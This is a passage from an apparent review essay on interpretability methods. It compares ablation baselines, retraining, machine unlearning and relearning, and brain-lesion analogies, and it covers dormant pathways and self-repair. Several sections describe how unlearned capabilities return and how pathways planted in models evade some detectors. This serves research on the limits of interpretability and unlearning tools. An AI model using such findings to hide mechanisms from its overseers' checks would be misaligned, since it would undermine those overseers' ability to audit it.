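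The method can detect content when the content matters. At the fork, mean ablation moves g by 2, to 4, and the agent goes to the target half the time. Moving g by 2 the other way gives 0 or 8, and the agent goes to the target 99.97% of the time. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, real and shuffled changes had significantly different effects in seven of twelve layers. Mean ablation did more damage in five of them.

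However, the control is imperfect because it adds noise to the block's output but leaves that output in place, while mean ablation removes the information. Equal damage shows that the amount of damage is poor evidence of what the block contributed, but not that losing the information was harmless. Content also mattered much more when Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks together. Performance fell by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the separate losses, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' changes aligned with one another.

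The reference distribution affected this test too. On larger images, mean ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the shuffled changes when Kousar and Zia recomputed the means for that image size, but the difference disappeared when they used means from the smaller images.

### Whether naming the question settles the dispute

Another commenter on the post by Miller and colleagues objected that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. The commenter's example was that zero ablation is the right choice for learning how a network produces a behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues replied that this was the point they had been trying to make. Their view therefore allows that some baselines are better than others for a given purpose.

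This view resolves some of the disagreement. Someone who zeroes a circuit's surroundings and someone who replaces them with task means can report different circuits without either being wrong. But much of the variation in their own experiments comes from choices that aren't meant to change the question, such as whether to take the mean over four prompts or a hundred.

The choice between the mean and resampling is a harder case. According to Miller and colleagues, both delete what varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant, so the circuit should face the same task under both. Yet the sports circuit fell to 0% under one of them. Resampling could be said to test whether the circuit can overcome evidence for a different sport. But writing any value into a network tests what happens with that value there, and this need not answer a question about removal. The extra noise from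 resampling may also explain part of the difference. In Kousar and Zia's smallest model, resampling did significantly more damage than the mean in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) subtracts the effect of deleting a component from the effect of swapping it, and takes a positive difference as a sign that the component carries content. In GPT-2 Small, on a factual recall task, the two groups of components it focused on had positive differences whether the deletion used zero or the mean. The result for the mean is weak evidence, because both effects are squared changes in the output, and random swaps double the change from mean deletion when the later computation is linear. The difference is then positive for any component whose activation varies and affects the output.

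For goals, the view is most useful as a way to rule baselines out. Suppose the constant k in the earlier agent, which goes right with probability sigmoid(k(g − 4)), instead depends on an instruction. It is 2 when the agent is told to seek the target and 0 when it is told to wander. Now replace k with its mean during a run in which the agent is seeking:

| Runs used for the mean | Value of k | Chance of reaching the target |
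|---|---|---|
| Seeking | 2 | 98% |
| Half seeking, half wandering | 1 | 88% |
| Wandering | 0 | 50% |

All three are mean ablations of the same component. The mean over seeking runs still includes the goal, so it can't show what the agent would do without it, and the mixed mean leaves the agent with a weaker version of the goal. Only the mean over wandering runs can show what the agent would do without the goal, because the agent lacks the goal in those runs.

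An agent that always seeks the target has no runs without that goal to average over. Li and Janson's optimal constant can't replace them, because it is the unique answer to a different question. The question "What would this agent be without its goal?" still needs a single answer, which a list of what each baseline preserves doesn't provide. An obvious candidate for the standard of comparison is a model that never acquired the goal.

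## The view that removal means matching a model that never learned it

To find out what an agent would be without its goal, one could train another agent without whatever gave the first one the goal. The second agent is a reference model, meaning a model trained without the thing to be removed. Those who define removal as matching a reference model hold that overwriting activations can only approximate absence. An ablated network keeps the weights that training fitted while the component was working, and overwriting the component's activations doesn't change those weights, whatever value is used.

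Retraining also makes the choice of baseline almost irrelevant. Zeroing g was destructive at the fork because of the −8 in sigmoid(2g − 8). Suppose we train a new agent to copy the intact agent's moves with g held at 0. The new agent doesn't need the −8 and learns to go right half the time, for a loss of 0.60 nats. Holding g at 4 or 100 leads to the same behaviour, because training can offset any constant. Random swaps also lead to this behaviour, because the new agent learns to ignore g.

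### Removing and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to test methods that estimate which pixels matter to an image classifier. Researchers had usually overwritten the supposedly important pixels and measured how far accuracy fell. But a picture full of blank pixels is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so accuracy might fall for that reason alone.

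The remove-and-retrain test ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance and replaces the top share with the average colour. It then trains a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better estimate of importance. Many popular methods did no better on this test than picking pixels at random.

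On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network classified 76.68% of images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a mean value cut this to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, averaged over five runs. The altered images still held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so lost information explains at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. This shows that even a mean can be very far from neutral when it replaces most of the input.

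Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, place retraining among the other ways to remove part of an input. They show that 26 methods for explaining predictions all work by removing features and seeing what changes. If f is the original model and x_S holds the values of the features that stay, each method needs some function F(x_S) that makes a prediction without the rest. These are five of the options:

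| How the features are removed | Prediction F(x_S) |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | f(x_S, 0) |
| Averaged over values from other inputs | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
| Averaged over values that fit the features that stay | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |
| Set to zero, in a model that saw such gaps in training | f(x_S, 0) |
| Left out of a separate model's training | f_S(x_S) |

Covert and colleagues require that F(x_S) stay the same whatever values the removed features had. Blurring part of a photograph fails this requirement because a large object, such as a mountain, remains visible. They argue that only averaging f's output over the distribution of the removed features given x_S is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If f gives the true probabilities, this average gives the true probabilities given x_S, and so would a perfectly trained separate model that sees only x_S. Real networks fall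 short of this, so the two methods can differ. Covert and colleagues point out that the separate model's predictions are not based on the original model.

### The retrained model as the standard for forgetting

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model, for instance after a privacy request or a copyright dispute. The data to be removed are called the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. The standard for comparison is a model trained from scratch on the retain set. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. Gradient ascent, for example, changes the weights to increase the model's loss on the forget set. Researchers measure how closely the adjusted model matches the retrained one.

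The simplest measure compares outputs, such as accuracy on the two sets. A model can score well on it even if its internal representations barely change. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) tested methods for forgetting 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found that the methods mainly modified the last layer and left the original representations in place. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model, whose activations hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers.

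Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* that an unlearned model and a retrained model with identical outputs can give different outputs after a single step of further training. Suppose the last layer outputs w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are features that earlier layers compute. In the unlearned model, φ₂ is still 5 on forgotten material and 0 elsewhere, but w₂ is 0. In the retrained model, φ₂ is always 0. If φ₁ and w₁ are the same in both models, their outputs are identical on every input.

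Suppose we train the last layer of each model for one step on a forgotten example whose output is too low by 1, with a step size of 0.1. In the unlearned model, w₂ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 5 = 0.5, which raises the output on all forgotten material by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. In the retrained model, w₂ doesn't change. In general, a step on example x′ changes the output on x in proportion to φ(x) · φ(x′). The two models' outputs stay equal after any step only if these products match for all pairs of inputs, which requires essentially the same features at the same strengths.

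### Forgotten material that returns

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the most favourable case, an unlearned model whose outputs match the reference model's almost perfectly. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero.

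Next they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model. A third network, trained from random weights to copy the reference model in the same way, was about as slow as the reference. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. The speed of relearning therefore depended on what was left in the weights, which had not been visible in the outputs.

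Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods and then trained a fresh network to copy the result. The copy relearned the removed material much more slowly than the unlearned model itself. A variant that uses less compute adds noise to the old weights instead of starting afresh. It could match the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes.

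Forgotten material can return even when the further training doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a language model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of those authors. They then trained it on questions that asked for the full names of other authors. The forgotten names came back, in one setting after only a few updates. In that setting, training on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations brought back nothing, even though those questions contained the names. The form of the sentence mattered more than its topic. Data about other people can't have taught the model the missing names, so its weights must still have held them.

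*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces an unlearning method and tests it by training the models on the forget set again. The method resisted relearning for longer than three standard ones, but not as well as retraining without the forget set.

By this standard an ablation is a very shallow removal, since the behaviour returns as soon as the researcher stops overwriting the representation, with no further training. A fairer test would be to keep overwriting it while retraining the network, and compare how quickly the network and the reference model learn the behaviour. A quick recovery would suggest that the rest of the network still held most of what the behaviour requires.

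### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem with brains. In 2015, Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues compared temporarily silencing a brain area with a drug to destroying it with a lesion. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how the comparison began by accident. The team had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern, and the rats stopped doing so when the drug muscimol was injected into part of their motor cortex. That would normally count as evidence that the area produces the movement.

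One injection damaged a rat's motor cortex, so the researchers destroyed that part completely and tested the rat ten days later. It could still press the lever correctly, with no practice in between. The difference held up in more rats. In zebra finches, silencing an area called Nif ruined the birds' courtship song, but birds whose Nif has been destroyed can still sing. According to Yirka (2015), in *Researchers find discrepancies in brain reactions*, lesions at first had the same effect as silencing, but the effect soon wore off.

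The finches' song depends on HVC rather than Nif, but HVC receives input from Nif, so abruptly silencing Nif disturbs activity in HVC. After a lesion, the disturbance fades within days as the song returns, which is consistent with HVC regulating its own activity back to normal. Nif resembles the attention head that always adds 100 to the residual stream, because later layers have adjusted to its output. An ablated network is like a bird whose Nif has just been silenced, but its weights are fixed, so it has no chance to recover unless it is retrained.

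Recovery could also happen because another brain area takes over the job. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised a way to distinguish the two explanations. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials. The mice did badly on those trials. The researchers then silenced the area throughout each session for six days, and performance largely recovered on the first day.

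When Quintana and colleagues went back to silencing the visual cortex on a third of the trials, the mice failed on those trials again. If a downstream area had merely adjusted to the missing input, occasional silencing should no longer have made them fail. The researchers conclude that the mice normally rely on the visual cortex but can use other areas when it is unavailable for long. A skill that survives a lesion may therefore have depended on the destroyed area beforehand.

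Permanent damage and temporary inactivation can even have opposite effects in people. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) cites studies of the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. Permanent damage there impaired people's ability to suppress eye movements, while temporary inactivation with magnetic pulses improved it.

### A different model from the one in hand

A retrained network can find another way to do the task, as the mice did. In the conditional resampling example, the fork agent steers by g and ignores g₂, which indicates the same side as g 90% of the time. An agent trained without g can learn to follow g₂ and reach the target 90% of the time. As with conditional resampling, this result shows what an agent could do without g but reveals very little about the original agent, which can do no better than chance once g is removed.

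Li and Janson rule out retraining and leave the rest of the model unchanged, because they want to interpret that particular model. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network they evaluate is not the one for which they ranked the pixels by importance. But they argue that when accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

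One of Hooker and colleagues' own examples shows what retraining can miss. They fitted a linear model to generated data with 16 numbers per example, only four of which carried information about the label. All 16 contained the same noise in different amounts, and the best linear model uses the other twelve to cancel the noise in those four. When the twelve were removed first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly because it depended on them. Retrained models lost no accuracy because they could cancel the noise with the four alone. Hooker and colleagues regard the original model's drop in accuracy as an error that retraining corrects, but it reflects a real dependence that retraining does not detect.

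For the same reason, *GANMEX* (2020) describes remove-and-retrain as indicating the key features in a dataset more than those a particular network uses. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, support this by removing pixels chosen without reference to any network. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was blanked, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was blanked. Scattered gaps are presumably easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels. Blurring an importance map also improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network.

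The reference model also varies from one training run to the next. Its accuracy may be stable, as in the ImageNet test, where it varied by only about 0.13 points over the five runs, but its internal features may not be. Dolgova and colleagues therefore compared groups of 20 networks, because ordinary variation between single networks could look like a failure to forget. They tried eight methods for making a small image classifier unlearn a fifth of its training images, and none came close to matching the retrained networks' features on those images.

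Matching the reference model can also require more than removal. Dolgova and colleagues constructed data in which a shortcut predicts the label everywhere. A second signal has the right sign in, for example, 99% of the data and the wrong sign in the other 1%, where it is 99 times stronger. The contributions from these two parts of the data cancel, so a network trained on everything relies on the shortcut. Without the 1%, the second signal is reliable, and a retrained network learns it and eventually relies on it almost entirely. The reference model then has a feature that the original lacks and that no ablation could produce.

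The same could happen with goals. An agent that never acquired one goal might have acquired another in its place, and it would then be a poor approximation of the original agent with that goal removed.

### What to withhold when the target is a goal

Unlearning researchers can usually identify the data they want a model to forget. For example, they can easily separate Korean text from English text, or multiplication problems from addition problems. Lee and colleagues note that when the aim is to remove a capability, the forget set need not come from the original training data, because it only has to illustrate the capability. But to train a reference model, someone still has to decide which data to leave out.

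This is much harder for a goal. Suppose an agent learned to reach a target in mazes because it received a reward for doing so. Every training run contributed to both the goal and its ability to navigate. Removing the target from the mazes would produce an agent that lacks information about the target as well as the goal. Removing the reward might produce an agent that never learned to navigate. In a language model, the goal may come from scattered text that nobody could list.

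Defenders of the standard can reply that if the goal arose late in training, the reference model can be a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved just before that stage, rather than a model from an unrelated training run. The checkpoint and the finished model share most of their history, which should leave fewer accidental differences between them. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) used this kind of comparison for a language model fine-tuned on a set of questions and answers. After unlearning, the model's scores on questions similar to the forgotten ones mostly lay between those of the fine-tuned model and those of the model before fine-tuning, so some influence remained. In one case the score fell below that of the earlier model, which suggests that unlearning had damaged an ability the model had before it saw the data.

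However, a checkpoint lacks everything that the later stage taught, including skills unrelated to the goal. A twin avoids this by starting from the same weights as the original and going through the same training, except that something else replaces the material that produced the goal. Lee and colleagues did part of this in their arithmetic experiment, where both models trained for 1,000 steps and extra English text replaced multiplication and division in the reference model's data. Their English-only model was a looser match because it trained on half as much text as the bilingual one.

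Twins that start from the same weights may still end up with different features, and a twin can still learn the same behaviour in another way. Researchers also have to choose what replaces the missing training data, so the problem of choosing a baseline returns. A maze agent's twin could receive its reward at random moments, for exploring, or for reaching a different object. Random rewards would probably come closest to training an agent with no goal, but that agent might never learn to get through a maze.

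## Whether unnatural internal states spoil the result

Retraining lets a network adapt to whatever value an ablation inserts. Without retraining, the later layers may receive a state that no ordinary input produces. Defenders of resampling object to zero and mean ablation partly for this reason. But resampling can produce unnatural states too, and an unnatural state doesn't always spoil the result.

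### Mixing two natural states

Grant and colleagues give a simple geometric argument that combining values from natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations, and its natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r. One natural state is at the right-hand edge, c + (r, 0), and another is at the top, c + (0, r). Replacing the first entry of the second state with that of the first gives c + (r, r), which is √2r from the centre, about 41% farther than any natural state.

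More generally, if the two states differ from the centre by u and v, the mixture falls outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². This happens for about 9% of random pairs when the natural states fill the disc evenly. When they lie on a ring, as with the days of the week, almost every mixture leaves the ring. The worst case gets worse as more inputs are combined, because if the natural region is a ball, pieces from m inputs can add up to a point √m times its radius from the centre. For the 51 inputs that one causal-scrubbing run combined, that would be about seven times the radius, although random pieces would rarely all be extreme.

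Grant and colleagues also prove that mixing entries can leave the natural region unless every combination of the entries' natural values is itself natural. A convex region with this property is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Real networks are unlikely to have such regions because their activations carry related information. For example, in the agent that halts when g and g₂ disagree, resampling g alone can produce a disagreement that no real fork produces.

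### Distance moved and distance from natural states

Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention move activations from their natural distribution. One adds the difference between two average activations, and another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third uses distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than one natural sample was from another.

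None of these interventions is zero, mean or resample ablation. For those three, we can calculate the average squared distance an activation moves. If the activation has total variance V and mean μ, this distance is V for mean ablation and 2V for resample ablation, as before, and V + |μ|² for zero ablation.

Distance alone can be a misleading measure of how unnatural an ablated activation is. Suppose an activation has 768 entries that vary independently, each with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Zero ablation moves it by about 62, resampling by about 39 and mean ablation by about 28. Two natural activations are also about 39 apart, so a natural activation is usually closer to the mean than to another natural activation. A detector based on the distance to the nearest natural state would therefore rate the mean as more natural than a new natural activation. But no natural activation is close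 to the mean, and a unit that responded to distance from the mean would easily distinguish it from natural activations. Entries in real networks are correlated, which weakens the effect.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Whether a departure from natural internal states matters depends on what the later layers do with it. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two entries. Changing them from (3, 4) to (8, −1) may create a pair that never occurs naturally, but the sum is still 7, so the output is the same. In general, if a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to h doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless.

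A change can also leave the output the same when later layers read the entry that changed. For example, they may use only the sign of an entry whose size normally rises and falls with that of another entry. Replacing a large positive value with a small positive one then breaks the usual relation but leaves the output unchanged. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change does harm depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out by the final layer can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

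They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. In their example, a network has three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network answers A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit adds the first two entries and subtracts the last two, so it outputs zero on all four states.

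Adding the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state makes the network answer A in both cases. But the first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no natural A state activates. The A answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that this direction carries the distinction.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point between natural A states. The third unit switches off and the network no longer answers A, which they take as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused the effect. But that nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A states, and the network gives it a score of 0. The check would therefore reject an intervention that moved a B state exactly to the mean of A. The later layers can respond unnaturally to a point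 even when it lies between natural states, which is a problem for mean ablation too.

Swaps can also activate a mechanism that cancellation normally hides. Suppose a network's decision is the sign of h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with a total of −1. Swapping only h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with a total of −1, the same as the second input's. A researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the decision, although on natural inputs the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together would not have changed the total. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

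An intervention may also have effects that appear only in contexts that were not tested. In an extension of the three-unit network, a further signal can make the network answer C. The signal must exceed 1.25 on natural states, but only 0.75 after the intervention. Tests that use only signals below 0.75 would not reveal this change. Similarly, an ablated agent could behave normally in every test maze and fail in a slightly different one.

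### Misinformation as the test

Li and Janson doubt that "off-distribution" is a useful criterion for internal components, because the neurons in a layer are so closely related that almost every intervention is off-distribution. They propose asking instead whether the replacement gives the later layers false information, which they call spoofing.

This test accepts an unnatural value if the later layers process it like the original, which makes it more lenient than requiring natural states. It is stricter in another respect, because it also counts a natural g as harmful if g comes from a fork with the target on the other side.

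This seems a better criterion than distance, but it is hard to apply. The ablation loss gap can't show whether it is met, since an ablation could leave the predictions intact by activating a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. "Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" acknowledges in an appendix that optimal ablation may do this, but considers it unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many spare mechanisms would waste a model's capacity.

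The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* shows how an unnatural state could spoil the result, using a network with three modules that falls back on M3 only when M2 is exactly 0. Setting M2 to 0 does less damage than setting it to any other constant, because 0 activates a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers disagree about how much such pathways distort results in real models. The debate began with swaps that replace an activation's component along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap can change the output as expected even if the network never uses that direction for the task.

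They illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first activation varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose x is 1, and we replace the component of its activations along the direction halfway between the first two axes with the component from an input of 5. The inputs differ along the first axis but not the second, yet the swap adds 2 to both activations, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃, the activation that normally carries the number.

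Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that encode which of the two names comes first. They searched a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell, as a percentage of the original lead. A value above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

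| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that they treat as unread | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and swapping the whole activation slightly favored the correct name. The residual-stream direction did not have this problem. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers. They therefore expect to find one in almost any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

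Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in ways that don't affect the next layer, so a good direction will often have an unread part. They apply the test to h₃ in the small network. Removing the unread part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. So the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as correct seems to fail the test.

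This counterexample depends on the arrow being shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along an arrow of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But their misleading direction also passes, because the small network has only one output, and that output depends on only one direction. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works.

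Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The swap in the feed-forward layer made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues interpret the low figure as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. In a separate test on factual recall, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might have learned only to produce that one answer.

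Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Both sides accept that the interventions change the output, but they disagree about whether the change reveals a structure that the network contains or one that the intervention creates.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. If a direction in the feed-forward layer has an effect of 46.7% and the whole activation has an effect of −8%, the rest of the activation would contribute about −55%. The effect of the residual-stream direction is also larger than that of its whole activation, by 17 percentage points, so an excess alone does not indicate a dormant pathway.

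Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training. The usual objective rewards a direction for a larger effect even after the effect exceeds that of the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output changed the verdict on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire review. Training the direction to match the effect of a full replacement removed most of the excess. So if a "goal direction" was trained to change an agent's behaviour as much as possible, a large effect is weak evidence that the agent stores its goal there.

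### Planted pathways

Debates like this are hard to settle because nobody knows which mechanism a real model used on a given run. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to trained models. Its experiments covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

In each configuration with pathways, Liu and Chen added 24 units that read from a later layer. Each unit activates only if its input exceeds a threshold, which they set slightly above the highest value on any test prompt. The units are therefore inactive in normal runs and don't change the model's decisions. But an intervention that moves the later layer beyond its usual range can activate them, which then pushes the model towards one answer or another.

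The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". The interventions included swapping whole activations between matched prompts, shifting activations along the difference between two averages, and swapping along learned directions. Liu and Chen counted an intervention as successful if it produced the other prompt's answer. If switching off the planted units changed the answer back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

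They then tested whether detectors could tell these wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges below cover both tasks and all four models.

| Detector | Score when single units leave their normal range | Score when every unit stays in range |
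|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the local pattern of natural states (local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test for harmful departures | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later units within their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Fitting later activations to similar natural ones, then holding units in range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

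The first two detectors measure distance at the place of the intervention. On the "he" or "she" task, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model, which is worse than chance. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were generally closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. In a separate small network, these detectors also flagged over 90% of harmless departures when set to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

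The better detectors measure what happens after the intervention. One reruns the model while keeping each later feed-forward unit within the range it has in natural runs that end in the same answer. If the answer loses much of its lead over the alternatives, the decision depended on unusual activity. A harmless departure scores zero because it causes no unusual activity in later layers for the rerun to remove.

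This works much less well when the planted pathway spreads its effect over 128 existing units and keeps each within its normal range, so that only the combination of values is unusual. On the three larger models, the detector's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. First fitting the later activations to the local pattern of natural ones raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models, and to 0.85 for "is" or "are" in Qwen2.5-7B. But for "he" or "she", it was still only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2.

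Training made the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen trained directions in models with planted pathways that pushed single units out of range. Between 81% and 100% of the directions' successes relied mostly on the planted units. On the other task in GPT-2, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most about 7%. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training cut the share on the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 from nearly 100% to under 5%, and the directions still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases.

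The study tested swaps and learned directions. It didn't compare zero, mean and resample ablation, so it doesn't show which of them activates hidden pathways most often. It didn't test optimal ablation either. Optimal ablation also chooses a value by its effect on the model's behaviour, so it might activate hidden pathways in a similar way, but that value is a constant and can't pass on information about the input as a swap can.

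### How often it happens in ordinary models

Planted pathways show what a detector can find but not how common hidden pathways are, so Liu and Chen also tested unmodified models. With ordinary swaps, average differences and learned directions, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended heavily on later units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, none did.

Liu and Chen then searched for directions that work when the most obvious ones are excluded. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes depended heavily on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task did, when the search excluded the ordinary learned direction and the direction along which activations vary most. These units are normally active but were driven outside their usual range. Liu and Chen treat these cases only as candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism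 and later layers may compensate when the detector holds units in range.

The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that hidden pathways involving out-of-range units are uncommon in those models. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved such units. But it caught at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed in range, so it could easily have missed such cases in the unmodified models.

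The downstream test also needs natural runs that end in the same answer as the ablated run. For an ablated agent at the fork, such runs exist for a single move, since the intact agent sometimes goes left and sometimes right. But if the agent has always pursued its target, there are no natural runs without the goal to compare with.

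## Whether the rest of the network makes up for the loss

A pathway that becomes active only under an ablation can also hide the damage by supplying what the ablated component used to provide. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. The ablation replaces the component's output to the residual stream with a baseline, later components receive the altered stream and produce different outputs, and those outputs partly restore the original prediction. Self-repair happens within one run and with fixed weights, unlike the recovery of unlearned material through further training.

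### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to the right answer's logit when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components respond. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* defines self-repair as the difference between the two. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3.

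A large direct effect can leave almost no total effect, and for more than one reason. Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and a later head B reads what A writes. In one network B is a backup, and in another it is a counterweight:

| Contribution to the lead | Backup: intact | Backup: A zeroed | Counterweight: intact | Counterweight: A zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
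| Head B | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total lead | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

In both networks, A has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0.5, so the measured self-repair is 2.5. In one network, B is a backup that is inactive while A is active and performs A's function when A's output is removed. In the other, B is a counterweight that normally cancels most of A's output and has nothing to cancel once A is ablated. Only the network with the backup still performs A's function after the ablation. Zeroing B as well lowers that network's lead to 1 but changes nothing in the network with the counterweight.

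### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the most likely next word, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely word, but they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that word was ablated. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

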